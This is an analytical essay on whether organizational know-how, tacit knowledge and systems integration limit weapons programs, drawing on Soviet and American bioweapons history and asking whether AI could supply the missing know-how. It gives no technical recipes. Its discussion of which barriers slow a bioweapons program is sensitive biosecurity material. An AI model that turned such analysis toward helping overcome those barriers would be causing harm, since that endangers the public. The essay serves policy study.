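# Organizational know-how as a barrier to building weapons, and whether AI can supply it

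## What is organizational know-how, and why can skilled people fail without it?

Organizational know-how is an organization's ability to divide a large task, coordinate the people who carry it out, learn from failure and combine the results into a working whole. Management scholars use the idea to help explain why one company builds a reliable engine while another with similar machines and similarly trained staff does not. Since the 1990s, sociologists and historians have applied it to nuclear and biological weapons programs, several of which spent heavily and hired capable people but produced little.

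They argue that a weapons program depends less on any one technician's skill than on a lasting group that holds knowledge in common, passes it on and makes separately developed parts work together. In their view, skilled individuals tend to fail without such a group, even when they have the documents, materials and money.

This runs against the popular idea of de-skilling, which holds that a new tool lets less trained people do what once took experts. Commentators have applied the idea to biological weapons since the 1980s. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) lists synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing method CRISPR and now artificial intelligence (AI) among the technologies that have prompted it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an economist by training who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, drew on studies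 of past programs to explain how organization affects biological weapons work in her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) and her 2014 book of the same title. The article argues that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success, because the organization of work, the management and the social setting can advance a program or block it.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

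*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can therefore store, copy and hand over impersonally. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Decades earlier, the philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to state the rule she follows, and reading the rule would not keep a beginner upright.

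The bracket in MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition allows for two kinds of know-how: some is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble to write it down, and some cannot be put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar distinction in her book, drawing on the sociologist of science Harry Collins. Philip Egert explains in a set of reviews of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*) that she separates know-how that people could put into words, but usually notice and pass on only when they meet, from know-how that rests on unconscious habits or is too complex to state. People acquire the second kind only through long collaboration.

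How much of a craft falls on each side of that line affects how much better advice could help a beginner. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) argues that analysts who expect AI systems to remove the tacit barrier have implicitly narrowed the term to laboratory tips that someone could write down. She says that instructions from an AI system are still explicit knowledge, that they confer no manual skill, and that a reader without a grounding in the field cannot tell a sound instruction from a faulty one. That last point seems strong, but the rest of the argument proves less than it appears to. A system that answers follow-up questions may draw out much of the know-how that is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down. The size of that share has to be measured, because it can't be settled by definition.

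The historical record does show how little of a piece of work ends up on paper. Egert describes a much-debated virology experiment that a large team, working in one place, spent ten years preparing and four more carrying out, and then published as an eight-page article in *Science*. Even complete written procedures have to be adapted for use elsewhere, because they carry assumptions about the equipment, supplies and people at the place where they were written. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) reports that one Soviet plant had extensive protocols and samples from the institute that designed a weapon, but still needed the designers on site and then three more years of adaptation.

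### Where know-how sits

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term "reservoirs" for the places that hold the know-how missing from a program's documents. One is the individual, who develops skills through years of practice that nobody else has in quite the same form, and who may not be aware of using them. Another is the team, because people who work on a common project develop communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses. When the team breaks up, each member keeps a personal share, but the communal part tends to vanish. She also finds know-how in an organization's culture, meaning its habits of practice and reasoning, and in the structure of its work, which can help people learn from one another or keep them from doing so.

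She takes the idea of reservoirs from research on firms, above all Linda Argote's. In *Knowledge transfer*, Argote and Ingram (2000) describe an organization as members, tasks and tools, and the networks that connect them. Some networks connect elements of one kind, such as members who talk to each other, tasks that follow one another, or tools that work together. Others connect different kinds, such as members to tasks, and one connects all three by specifying who does what with which tool. Performance improves when these networks fit one another. A network moved to a new place has to fit there too, and Argote and Ingram propose that interactions among people, tasks and tools are the least likely to fit. It is therefore much easier to hire a person or buy a machine than to acquire the pattern of work in which they were useful.

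One example is transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Argote and Ren, 2012) lists signs researchers use to recognize it: members specialize in remembering different things, trust one another's expertise, and work together smoothly. It grows through a feedback loop. When someone answers a question well, colleagues start to send her similar questions and new information on the subject, which makes her more of a specialist. Each member can then draw on far more knowledge than one person could hold.

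Argote and Ren use a three-person market research team to illustrate what happens when somebody leaves. One member handles sampling and data analysis, another writes the questions, and a third runs the survey and deals with the client. When the question writer moves to a new firm, her colleagues there assume she will also do the sampling, so she is less useful even though she writes questions as well as before. In studies they cite as further evidence, surgeons who performed the same operation in different hospitals had dramatically different results from one hospital to the next, and people who moved between firms had the largest effect when they moved as a group.

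A routine lays down steps that do not depend on who carries them out, so an organization that runs on routines suffers less when staff leave. But routines suit work that repeats, and Argote and Ren cite a simulation in which transactive memory was more valuable when problems kept changing and old knowledge went out of date. Weapons development involves many changing problems, so a program probably can't rely on routines alone. Almost all of this evidence comes from companies, hospitals, small experimental groups and computer models. Applying it to weapons programs is a reasonable inference, but the case histories have to support it.

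### A framework for weapons programs

In her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses these ideas to judge how fast a biological weapons program is likely to move and how far it will get. She sorts the influences on a program into internal and external factors. In her account, they all matter because they affect whether people can create, share and use knowledge.

The internal factors are structure, management style and social context. Structure covers how a program divides its work and whether people on neighboring tasks ever meet. Management style ranges from trust to tyranny, according to Lynn Eden's summary in Eden and colleagues. Staff who expect punishment for failure have reason to hide it or invent results, which prevents others from learning from it. Social context matters because weapons programs bring together scientists from several disciplines, engineers and soldiers, who frame problems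 differently and may not share a technical vocabulary. One group's findings are then of little use to the next until someone explains them in terms that group understands.

The external factors are foreign technical help, the program's capacity to absorb it, political priority, money and location. Absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, depends on what the recipients already know, so the same assistance can speed up one program and do nothing for another. Political priority brings funds and stability, though leaders who care about a program may also interfere in its science. Location matters because local conditions and supplies affect the work, and because distance between sites keeps people apart.

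Somebody has to coordinate the two sets of factors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the outward-facing part of that job using the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of the heterogeneous engineer, who maintains the alliances that a long technical project needs. Her example is General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. He told political leaders what the scientists could and could not do, and kept support and money coming. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, gives the inward-facing role to Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, whom he rates higher as a manager than as a scientist.

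The reviewers admired the framework but found gaps in it. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who works on nuclear proliferation, complains that the book lacks a precise definition of success. A weapon that satisfies a general is harder to make than one that could kill many people, so a barrier to making the general's weapon may be less reassuring than it seems. In her reply in Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to a footnote where she defines an effective weapon as one that can produce mass casualties when delivered, as opposed to localized contamination. By that standard, the Soviet and American programs succeeded, even though they disappointed their military customers, while the programs of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed.

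Montgomery wanted a table comparing every case on every factor, which might have shown which conditions are necessary and which sufficient. She answered that the factors interact too closely for a table to represent them adequately. She may well be right, but Egert's summary of the book lists three internal and five external factors, and the book covers only five cases. With more factors than cases, and with factors that combine, readers cannot tell from the histories how much each one contributed, and almost any failure will have several possible explanations. The framework works well as a list of things to ask about a program, but it cannot yet support a statement such as "poor management delays a program by ten years".

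### Why a chain of stages is so unforgiving

Some of what the historians describe follows from arithmetic. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the O-rings, the seals whose malfunction in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine with thousands of other components. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers a product that takes n tasks to make. He defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, once that worker has done the task. Expected output is then

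E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the bracket. The skills multiply, so one very low value drags down the whole product whatever the others are. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot stand in for quality within a chain: two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

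A skilled person is therefore worth more among skilled colleagues. Suppose a program replaces someone whose q is 0.5 with someone whose q is 0.9. If the other tasks together preserve 90 percent of the value, the change adds 36 percentage points to the result. If they preserve 10 percent, the same replacement adds 4. Kremer built the theory to explain wages and the gap between rich and poor countries, and he concedes that each fact he cites in its favor may have other causes. The formula is better taken as a way of thinking about weapons programs than as a tested law about them.

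If a project has ten stages, each with a 0.5 probability of success, and every stage must succeed for the project to work, its chance of working is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024.

| Assumption | Chance that the whole project works | Compared with the starting case |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stages at 0.5, one try each | about 0.1% (1 in 1,024) | 1 |
| One stage raised to 0.95, the rest unchanged | about 0.19% (1 in 539) | 1.9 times |
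| All ten stages raised to 0.7 | about 2.8% (1 in 35) | 29 times |
| All ten stages at 0.5, up to three tries each | about 26% | 269 times |

A brilliant specialist at one stage would not quite double the odds of success, and even a perfect one could only double them, because the other nine stages would be as weak as before. A modest improvement at every stage raises the odds far more. This arithmetic underlies Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that threat assessments look at one stage, usually the earliest, and draw conclusions about the whole process.

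In the row with three tries, nobody has become more skilled, and each try still fails half the time. But a stage now fails only if all three tries do, which happens one time in eight, so the chance of getting through all ten stages is 0.875 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.26. The gain comes entirely from noticing a failure where it occurs and having the means to try again. If a fault showed up only at the end, the project would need 1,024 complete runs on average to succeed once, or more than 10,000 stages of work. If people notice each failure at once and repeat only the stage that failed, the average is 20 stages. Learning, which would give the second try better odds than the first, would increase the gain further.

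So the ability to detect and admit failure helps more in this example than a large rise in everyone's skill, which is one reason the framework includes management style. A retry also requires that enough time, money and material remain after the failed attempt. In one version of Kremer's model, workers perform tasks in sequence and can spot a defective item before wasting more work on it. Mistakes late in the sequence do the most damage because they destroy everything that went into the earlier steps.

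The example assumes that all stages have equal odds and that they fail independently. Assuming equal odds is a harmless simplification, but assuming independence is unrealistic when organizational know-how matters, because the same management and culture affect every stage. Suppose half of all organizations are well run and pass each stage nine times in ten, while the other half are badly run and pass each stage one time in ten. The average chance of passing a stage is still one half, but about 17 percent of projects now succeed, compared with 0.1 percent before, and nearly all the successes come from well-run organizations. Multiplying average odds to show that a weapon is nearly impossible to build therefore overstates the difficulty, perhaps by a lot. The same calculation strengthens the historians' claim that how people organize the work separates success from failure.

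### Coordination, and knowing how the parts fit

As a project adds people, the number of possible communication links grows faster than the number of people. In a group of n members, each can talk to n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Ten people have 45 and a hundred people have 4,950, so a group ten times the size has 110 times as many. No one can keep all of these links in use, so organizations split into teams. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and one leader from each team talks to the other leaders, they need only 495 links.

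With fewer links, when a member of one team notices something that matters to a member of another, the news has to pass through two leaders, either of whom may fail to see why it is important. The formula counts possible links, and most of them would be idle in any sensible project, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter. Transactive memory helps, since people who know who knows what can go straight to the right colleague. People who move between teams also help, because they carry that knowledge with them.

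People can also understand every part of a product without knowing how the parts fit together. A car designer who understands engines and brakes separately still has to know that a heavier engine shifts weight onto the front wheels and changes what the brakes must do. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, use this distinction to explain why some established firms fail when somebody rearranges an existing technology, changing the links between components but leaving the components much the same. The firms' knowledge of the components still mostly applies, but their knowledge of the links is built into how the organization works, including who reports to whom and which questions people think to ask, and it goes out of date without anyone noticing. Henderson and Clark say this loss is difficult for firms to recognize and hard to correct, and they support the argument with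 a study of companies that made photolithographic alignment equipment, used in producing semiconductors.

Systems integration is the work of joining separately developed parts and stages into one system. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) treats it as a barrier to biological weapons separate from acquiring expertise. Each stage between a dangerous agent and a deliverable weapon requires different skills, and each can undo what the previous one achieved. Her recommendations, including export controls, follow from this. Export controls hinder a covert program partly by forcing it to buy from scattered suppliers whose products may not work together, which creates new integration problems even when every purchase succeeds.

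### Evidence from military aircraft

If integration is a real barrier, it should also hinder rich states that try to copy conventional weapons they can see. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) disputes the opposite view, which many scholars of international relations used to hold. They expected a rising power to adopt the leaders' research and close the gap cheaply and quickly, which they called the advantage of backwardness.

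Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts, a century apart, to imitate a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a big-gun battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British superiority at sea. China, at the time they wrote, was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard, despite globalization, modern communications and cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an exponential rise in the complexity of weapons, which has made imitation harder even as information has become easier to get. Part of the reason is tacit knowledge. In an essay for War on the Rocks, they quote the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge is hard to steal when it cannot be written down.

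The rest of the reason looks much like Kremer's. Every subsystem of a modern fighter has to work, and a failure rate that sounds tiny may still be too high. The Gillis' *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) notes that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. It describes China as lagging in engines, aerospace software and stealth, with problems that had already troubled an older generation of its fighters. Small failure rates compound as a machine gets more complex. If a machine had 1,000 independent parts, each 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would work together only about 37 percent of the time.

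The comparison supports the general argument, but it applies less directly to the weapons in question. China was trying to match the world's best aircraft, which kept improving. A program that needs only a working weapon has a fixed goal, perhaps a design that others completed generations ago, and the growing complexity of the most advanced systems does not by itself make that goal harder to reach.

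Know-how may not fully explain the gap. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a critical reply in The Diplomat, cites export controls, intellectual property law and nonproliferation treaties as further reasons why second-tier powers fall behind. It argues that governments need such treaties because the technological barriers to diffusion are not high enough. It also faults the Gillis for saying little about the arms trade, through which states obtain weapons they cannot build.

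## What held back the Soviet and American biological weapons programs?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her argument mainly on the two largest biological weapons programs, the Soviet and the American. According to her book, the Soviet program lasted about sixty years and cost about $35 billion, while the American one lasted 27 years and cost about $700 million. The Soviet Union spent more than twenty times as much per year, although any conversion of secret Soviet budgets into dollars is rough. Both countries built and tested weapons, but neither program satisfied its own country's military. The Soviet program also worked largely on genetically engineered agents in its last two decades but never turned one into a weapon. She attributes most of the gap between spending and results to how the two countries organized the work.

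### Where the evidence comes from

Between 2008 and 2012 she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. She also did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, according to Egert's review in Eden and colleagues. Janne Nolan, who reviewed the book in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), adds that she used newly declassified archives. Former staff can describe things that were rarely written down, such as which results a laboratory made up. But they were speaking decades later, and a scientist whose project failed has a reason to blame the management. Scientists who call their own skills rare and hard to teach may be right, but the claim also flatters them.

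The written record is fuller for the American program than for the Soviet one, where members of the Politburo and the General Staff made the main decisions in secret. Some of what outsiders know about the Soviet military institutes comes from remarks that military scientists let slip to colleagues in the civilian part of the program, who later repeated them to researchers.

The best-known defector is Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, who ran a weapons plant in Kazakhstan and then rose to a senior post in Moscow before leaving for the United States. His memoir *Biohazard* calls the Soviet system "more successful than the Kremlin had ever dared to hope", nearly the opposite of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's verdict. Alibek was revealing a secret danger and stood to gain by making it look large. But part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. Alibek points to the size of the program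 and to stockpiles he puts at hundreds of tons, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks what new weapons the program delivered for its money.

### Moving production to Stepnogorsk

Her most detailed example of know-how that did not transfer is the plant at Stepnogorsk, a closed town in northern Kazakhstan. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Russian city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities had to cut back the work there, and they moved it to the new plant. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) dates the start of construction to 1982. The plant stood beside a civilian biotechnology factory, which supplied power, heat and qualified people. Alibekov became director at the end of 1983, and his deputy arrived from a military institute the next year. They brought in some of Russia's best biotechnologists and promising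 young scientists, and new staff took specialized courses at leading institutes.

The plant therefore had almost everything that money or rank could obtain. Even so, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that it needed the weapon's designers on site, despite having their protocols and samples. She says the same of a Soviet smallpox weapon, which also went from a Russian institute to a plant elsewhere. At Stepnogorsk, the designers filled the gaps in knowledge, and the staff then kept experimenting until the procedure suited their own site and expertise. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

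She gives five years for the whole effort and "three additional years" for the adaptation, which could mean five years in all or eight. Five fits her wording better, because she attributes the five years to both the gaps in knowledge and the adaptation. The "additional" years must then start when the visiting team had done its part. The dates in Bozheyeva and colleagues also support five years. They report that core specialists and equipment moved from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, and that Alibekov's team had its result in 1988.

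| If the count starts with | Five years in all ends in | Eight years in all ends in |
|---|---|---|
| the start of construction, 1982 | 1987 | 1990 |
| the new director's arrival, end of 1983 | end of 1988 | end of 1991 |
| the first transfers from Sverdlovsk, 1984 | 1989 | 1992 |

Eight years would fit a result in 1988 only if the count began around 1980, before the plant existed. The three years very probably fall within the five, though she gives no starting date. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, gives matching dates in *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*, but it lists Bozheyeva and colleagues' paper among its sources, so it isn't an independent check. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley contradicts these dates in her reply to the reviewers, where she puts the completion of the production process at Stepnogorsk in the early 1980s. Builders had barely started by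 then, and Hymans quotes a passage of her book that dates large-scale testing to the late 1980s, so "early" seems to be a mistake.

The episode is good evidence that documents, samples and trained people were not enough, but much weaker evidence of how many years the missing know-how added. The plant was still under construction and hiring during those years, growing from 350 employees in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. That would have taken time even with complete know-how, and nobody has separated this delay from the delay caused by missing know-how. Bozheyeva and colleagues also call the agent developed at Stepnogorsk the deadliest of its kind in the Soviet arsenal. If so, the staff improved on the original while relearning it, and the time spent on adaptation was not entirely lost.

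Secrecy hindered even the plant's leadership. Alibekov had to make the stages of work at Stepnogorsk fit together, but he could not read the whole plan. Caspian Post's *Kazakhstans Stepnogorsk* quotes a passage from the memoir in which an intelligence officer stood behind him while he read the decree that set out the plant's new task, and let him see only the sections about his own duties.

Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology, reached a similar conclusion in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She argues that money, recipes, equipment and buildings are not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon, which also requires the accumulated experience of the people who did the work. Her practical concern was "brain drain", the possibility that unemployed Soviet specialists would sell their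 skills abroad after 1991. If the skills are hard to pass on, officials who fund jobs for these specialists need to know which skills matter and who has them. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), she calls for ways to measure how this knowledge erodes.

Her work supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's but is not independent of it. Eden calls Vogel her closest collaborator, and the two worked together on *The Anthrax Diaries*, which Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* lists among its resources. A study by a historian with different training and different interviewees would add more confidence than another paper by either of them.

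### A system its leaders divided on purpose

The Red Army opened its first biological weapons laboratories in 1928, and the military institutes that grew from them answered to the Ministry of Defense. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Around the same time, its leaders set up a parallel network under civilian cover. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe a secret interagency council, founded in 1972, and an organization called Biopreparat, founded in 1973, which came to include some forty research and production facilities. Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry, but the Ministry of Defense paid for it and a lieutenant general headed it. Other institutes worked on diseases of crops and livestock, and the public health system's anti-plague institutes, which were mainly defensive, exchanged senior specialists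 with the weapons program.

These divisions helped to hide the program, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they also kept people from learning. Her book reports that the authorities deliberately avoided creating horizontal links between parts of the program so that no individual would know much about it, and that problems arose when work moved from laboratory to factory. According to Nolan, scientists had little chance to talk to one another even inside their own laboratories. Alex Spelling, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, mentions rivalry between service branches and between individual scientists, and the great distances between sites.

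The Soviet program was probably less divided than a phrase like "total compartmentalization" suggests. One directorate of the Ministry of Defense supervised both the military institutes and Biopreparat, and Bozheyeva and colleagues found that the two systems shared some technology and personnel. Stepnogorsk succeeded because it drew people from two military institutes and from the civilian factory next door. People could move between institutes when a superior ordered it, but they could not easily find out for themselves that someone in another institute had already solved their problem.

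Nolan reports that the Soviet government occasionally let scientists communicate more openly when it wanted to push an innovation through or raise production, and that success rates improved. This is some of the better evidence in the Soviet case because it compares people in the same system under different rules. But leaders presumably relaxed the rules for the projects they cared about most, which probably also got more money and attention.

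Political interference in the Soviet program began early. In 1936 Professor Ivan Velikanov led about a hundred people on the first expedition to an island test site in the Aral Sea. The researchers left in the autumn of 1937 amid security problems that included the arrest of Velikanov and other specialists. Bozheyeva and colleagues date the decision to resume testing there to 1952. Under Stalin, Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, gained power over Soviet biology, and many competent scientists lost their positions or worse. Later, the KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions, which represented the state rather than the workers, had representatives in every facility.

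Some scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had carried out directives knowing the work would fail. Others felt pressure to falsify results to protect themselves or their programs. Nolan cautions in a note that this problem isn't limited to dictatorships, comparing these cases with American missile defense, where critics say officials exaggerated test results to meet political expectations.

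Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, also treats concealment as central in *Living Weapons* (2009), but he worries that it helps programs escape scrutiny. He argues that weapons work overlaps with medical and defensive research, which makes it hard for civilian leaders to oversee a program and for foreign governments to assess it. He also considers biological weapons attractive to weaker states and to terrorists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would object to the idea that attraction leads to capability. Their accounts of secrecy are still compatible, because a program can escape supervision and also be bad at learning.

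In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, some Soviet facility directors and politicians found ways around the obstacles, used the country's older expertise and made real advances, but the program had no good way to spread those advances to other facilities. She titles her Soviet chapter "failed integration", while Nolan takes from the same book that Soviet experts became adept at turning basic research into weapons. Both can be true if integration worked inside certain facilities but failed between them.

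### An open program with nobody in charge

American officials studied the feasibility of biological weapons in 1941, and offensive work started in 1943 at Fort Detrick in Maryland. President Richard Nixon ended the program in 1969. Nolan reports that heavy secrecy in the program's early years caused problems much like the later Soviet ones. After those years, its scientists mixed freely with each other and with outside academics. If a program mainly needed contact between scientists, the American one should have done very well.

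In a chapter titled "scientific progress, operational failure", Egert credits the American program with a complete capability for research, production and testing. But after almost three decades, the program had not produced a weapon that suited American military doctrine or needs, and by her book's count it had only a small arsenal when it ended.

She traces the program's problems to its management, above the level of the laboratory. About a dozen agencies took part in decisions and wanted different things from the program. According to Eden's summary, it had no unified management and little coordination, and it was repeatedly reorganized. Even when a reorganization keeps the same staff and buildings, it separates people who have learned to rely on one another, and they need time to work out again who knows what. Spelling adds that the services and the professions competed, so individuals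 and institutions had reasons to keep their achievements to themselves.

The program had no one like Groves, who linked scientists and politicians on the atomic bomb project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that without such a person, no one remedied the program's thin financial and political support, and projects stopped and started. The gap between scientists and military users mattered just as much, because a laboratory can solve its technical problems and still produce something that commanders have no plan to use. Egert suspects that the program and military doctrine were at odds from the beginning. If so, better laboratory management would have changed little.

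| | Soviet program | American program |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work | about 60 | 27 |
| Political priority | high, with constant interference | generally low |
| Contact among scientists | restricted | broad after the early years |
| Coordination | many separate institutes with few sideways links | about a dozen agencies, repeated reorganizations |
| Result | several weapons based on classical agents, none on engineered ones | a small arsenal that did not meet military needs |

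### Did the Americans fail, or did they not try very hard?

A simpler explanation for the American result is that the government had little interest in biological weapons. Eden says the program was generally a low priority and recommends Frank Smith's *American Biodefense* (2014) on the reasons. Smith argues that the American armed forces thought about war in terms of bullets and explosives and never paid much attention to disease. If he is right, the bad coordination was a result of this lack of interest, because a service that has no use for a weapon does not assign its best manager to it or fight for its budget.

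Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists political priority among her external factors, so she can accept much of this argument. Whether the programs were held back by indifference or by the difficulty of managing the work still matters for applying her findings elsewhere. If indifference was the main obstacle, a government that cared could appoint a strong manager, pay for steady work and expect better results, but enthusiasm will not be enough if the work is hard to manage even for people who care.

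Her best evidence for the harder reading is the Soviet program, which had high priority and ample money. She says that by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a twenty-year head start. But the head start was closer to fifteen years, counting from the laboratories of 1928 to the start of American offensive work in 1943, and the arrests of 1937 interrupted it. High priority in the Soviet Union also brought political overseers. The two programs show that neither priority nor free contact among scientists is enough for success on its own. No biological weapons program has had both strong political backing and good management, so we cannot tell from history how much each contributes.

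Low priority probably explains much of the American outcome, especially the stop-and-go funding and the lack of a protector. It explains less well why coordination was so poor even when the program had money. A year-by-year history of budgets, reorganizations and results might settle the question. If output lagged even in well-funded years, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interpretation would be much more convincing.

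The nature of the weapons may also have held the programs back. The two programs had nearly opposite faults but disappointed their military customers in much the same way, and one thing they had in common was the kind of weapon. Hymans notes in his review that living things fit badly with the way armed forces prepare and store weapons, and Nolan mentions the weapons' limited use on a battlefield. A general might have rejected the product of even a perfectly run program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that good organization is so important because organisms are unpredictable. That is a fair point about the scientific difficulties, but it doesn't address the possibility that the military wanted a different kind of weapon.

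### What counts as success, and what Sverdlovsk shows

This problem of the customer underlies Hymans's complaint that the book does not define success precisely. The treaty does not help, because it defines a prohibited agent partly by its lack of a peaceful justification, so whether an agent is prohibited depends partly on what its possessor can claim to be doing. Scholars of nuclear weapons can at least use the date of a country's first nuclear test as a rough marker of success. Hymans wanted a similar marker for biological weapons so that researchers could compare countries and test the book's theory.

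Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to her footnote on mass casualties and also replies that nobody can identify the exact moment when a state crosses the line into biological weapons. She argues that almost every step also has a legitimate medical or industrial use, and that biology has no equivalent of the nuclear fuel cycle, the sequence of steps that yields material for a bomb. Several attempts to draw such a line have failed.

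Her footnote is an answer to the charge that she has no definition, but it creates a problem for the rest of the book. Both superpowers pass that test, so much of the evidence for their failure is instead about weapons that did not satisfy the military or that cost too much for what they did. Her factors may well explain why the programs were slow and wasteful, but that is a smaller claim than explaining why they failed, and Hymans's objection still holds in this form.

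Hymans also draws on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that at least 80 residents fell ill and at least 68 died. For a decade, Soviet and then Russian officials blamed infected meat or natural causes. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that Russian and American scientists, writing in *Science*, later confirmed that the wind had spread the infection and traced it to a military lab. Hymans thinks tens of thousands might have died if the wind had blown differently. Yet the Soviet program struggled for years to make a battlefield weapon. An army needs accurate targeting, quick and predictable effects, and safety for its own soldiers, while someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of these.

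Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to Hymans that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that the product was still under development. She adds that an agent alone is not a weapon, because a program still has to process it, produce it, design a means of delivery and test the result. All of this is correct, but it does not answer Hymans's question, which was whether mass killing is easier than military use. Her own definition refers to mass casualties and does not include military requirements. The years the Soviets spent trying to meet those requirements are therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to meet her definition.

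The Sverdlovsk accident is also limited as evidence for Hymans's view. He gives his figure of tens of thousands in a book review, without a calculation, and the actual death toll was about seventy. More importantly, the spores came from a large state establishment that had been working for decades. The accident suggests that such an establishment could cause great harm well before it had a weapon its own officers would accept. It is weak evidence about what people without such an establishment could do, and Hymans himself dismisses the lone terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction in his basement as a Hollywood fantasy.

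### How did such a badly run program achieve anything?

In her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the Soviet program's structure was the complete opposite of what the efficient use of knowledge requires. Hymans asks how, in that case, the Soviets accomplished anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley briefly credits the country's long tradition of research in the relevant sciences, which made it better able to absorb new knowledge. Hymans finds this plausible but incomplete, because a mismanaged program still had to make use of that tradition. Iraq, he says, also began with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with party loyalists.

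He suggests that the size and confusion of the Soviet system may have helped. Scientists in a sprawling program could keep some distance from Moscow, while the staff of a small one could not escape the dictator's attention. Fragmentation, which she counts as a major barrier, would then have partly protected the scientists. As an alternative explanation, he suggests that she goes too far in treating Soviet, Iraqi and cult management as the same model.

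She rejects the shelter theory. Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, she says, because political organizations had representatives in every facility. She adds that South Africa's program was completely free of political and military control, and that its director used this freedom to enrich himself. She credits the Soviet program's achievements to the directors and politicians who overcame the system's defects, and to the older scientific base.

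Hymans claimed that Soviet scientists had more freedom than Iraqi ones, not that freedom guarantees good work, so the South African example doesn't refute him. KGB officers were in every building, but that doesn't settle how much a capable director a thousand miles from Moscow could get away with. Her own account of successful directors seems to require that they could get away with something. That account also makes the theory harder to apply. If bad organization blocks a program except where talented people get around it, an outside analyst of a secret program needs to know whether it has such people, and an organization chart won't show that.

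Fragmentation could both help and hurt a weapons program. Suppose five institutes work separately on the same problem, each with a one in five chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, which is better than that of a single unified team with an even chance. Duplication is wasteful, but it protects against one wrong decision at the top. The benefit depends on the institutes being independent, and a common ideology or fear would make them less so. The benefit also disappears if the solution never leaves the building where someone found it, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says often happened. Hymans's theory has been neither tested nor refuted. A reasonable test would be to compare Soviet facilities by how closely Moscow watched them and by what each produced.

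### A poor test of genetic engineering

The failure with engineered agents is especially relevant to arguments about new technology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that the Soviet Union expanded its facilities enormously after 1972 and still produced no weapon of this kind. The program was ambitious. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas devote much of their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) to its institutes, workforce and research, and the Federation of American Scientists' notice of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, mentions years of work on genetic projects. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how much the Soviet Union built and attempted, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tries to explain why it produced so little.

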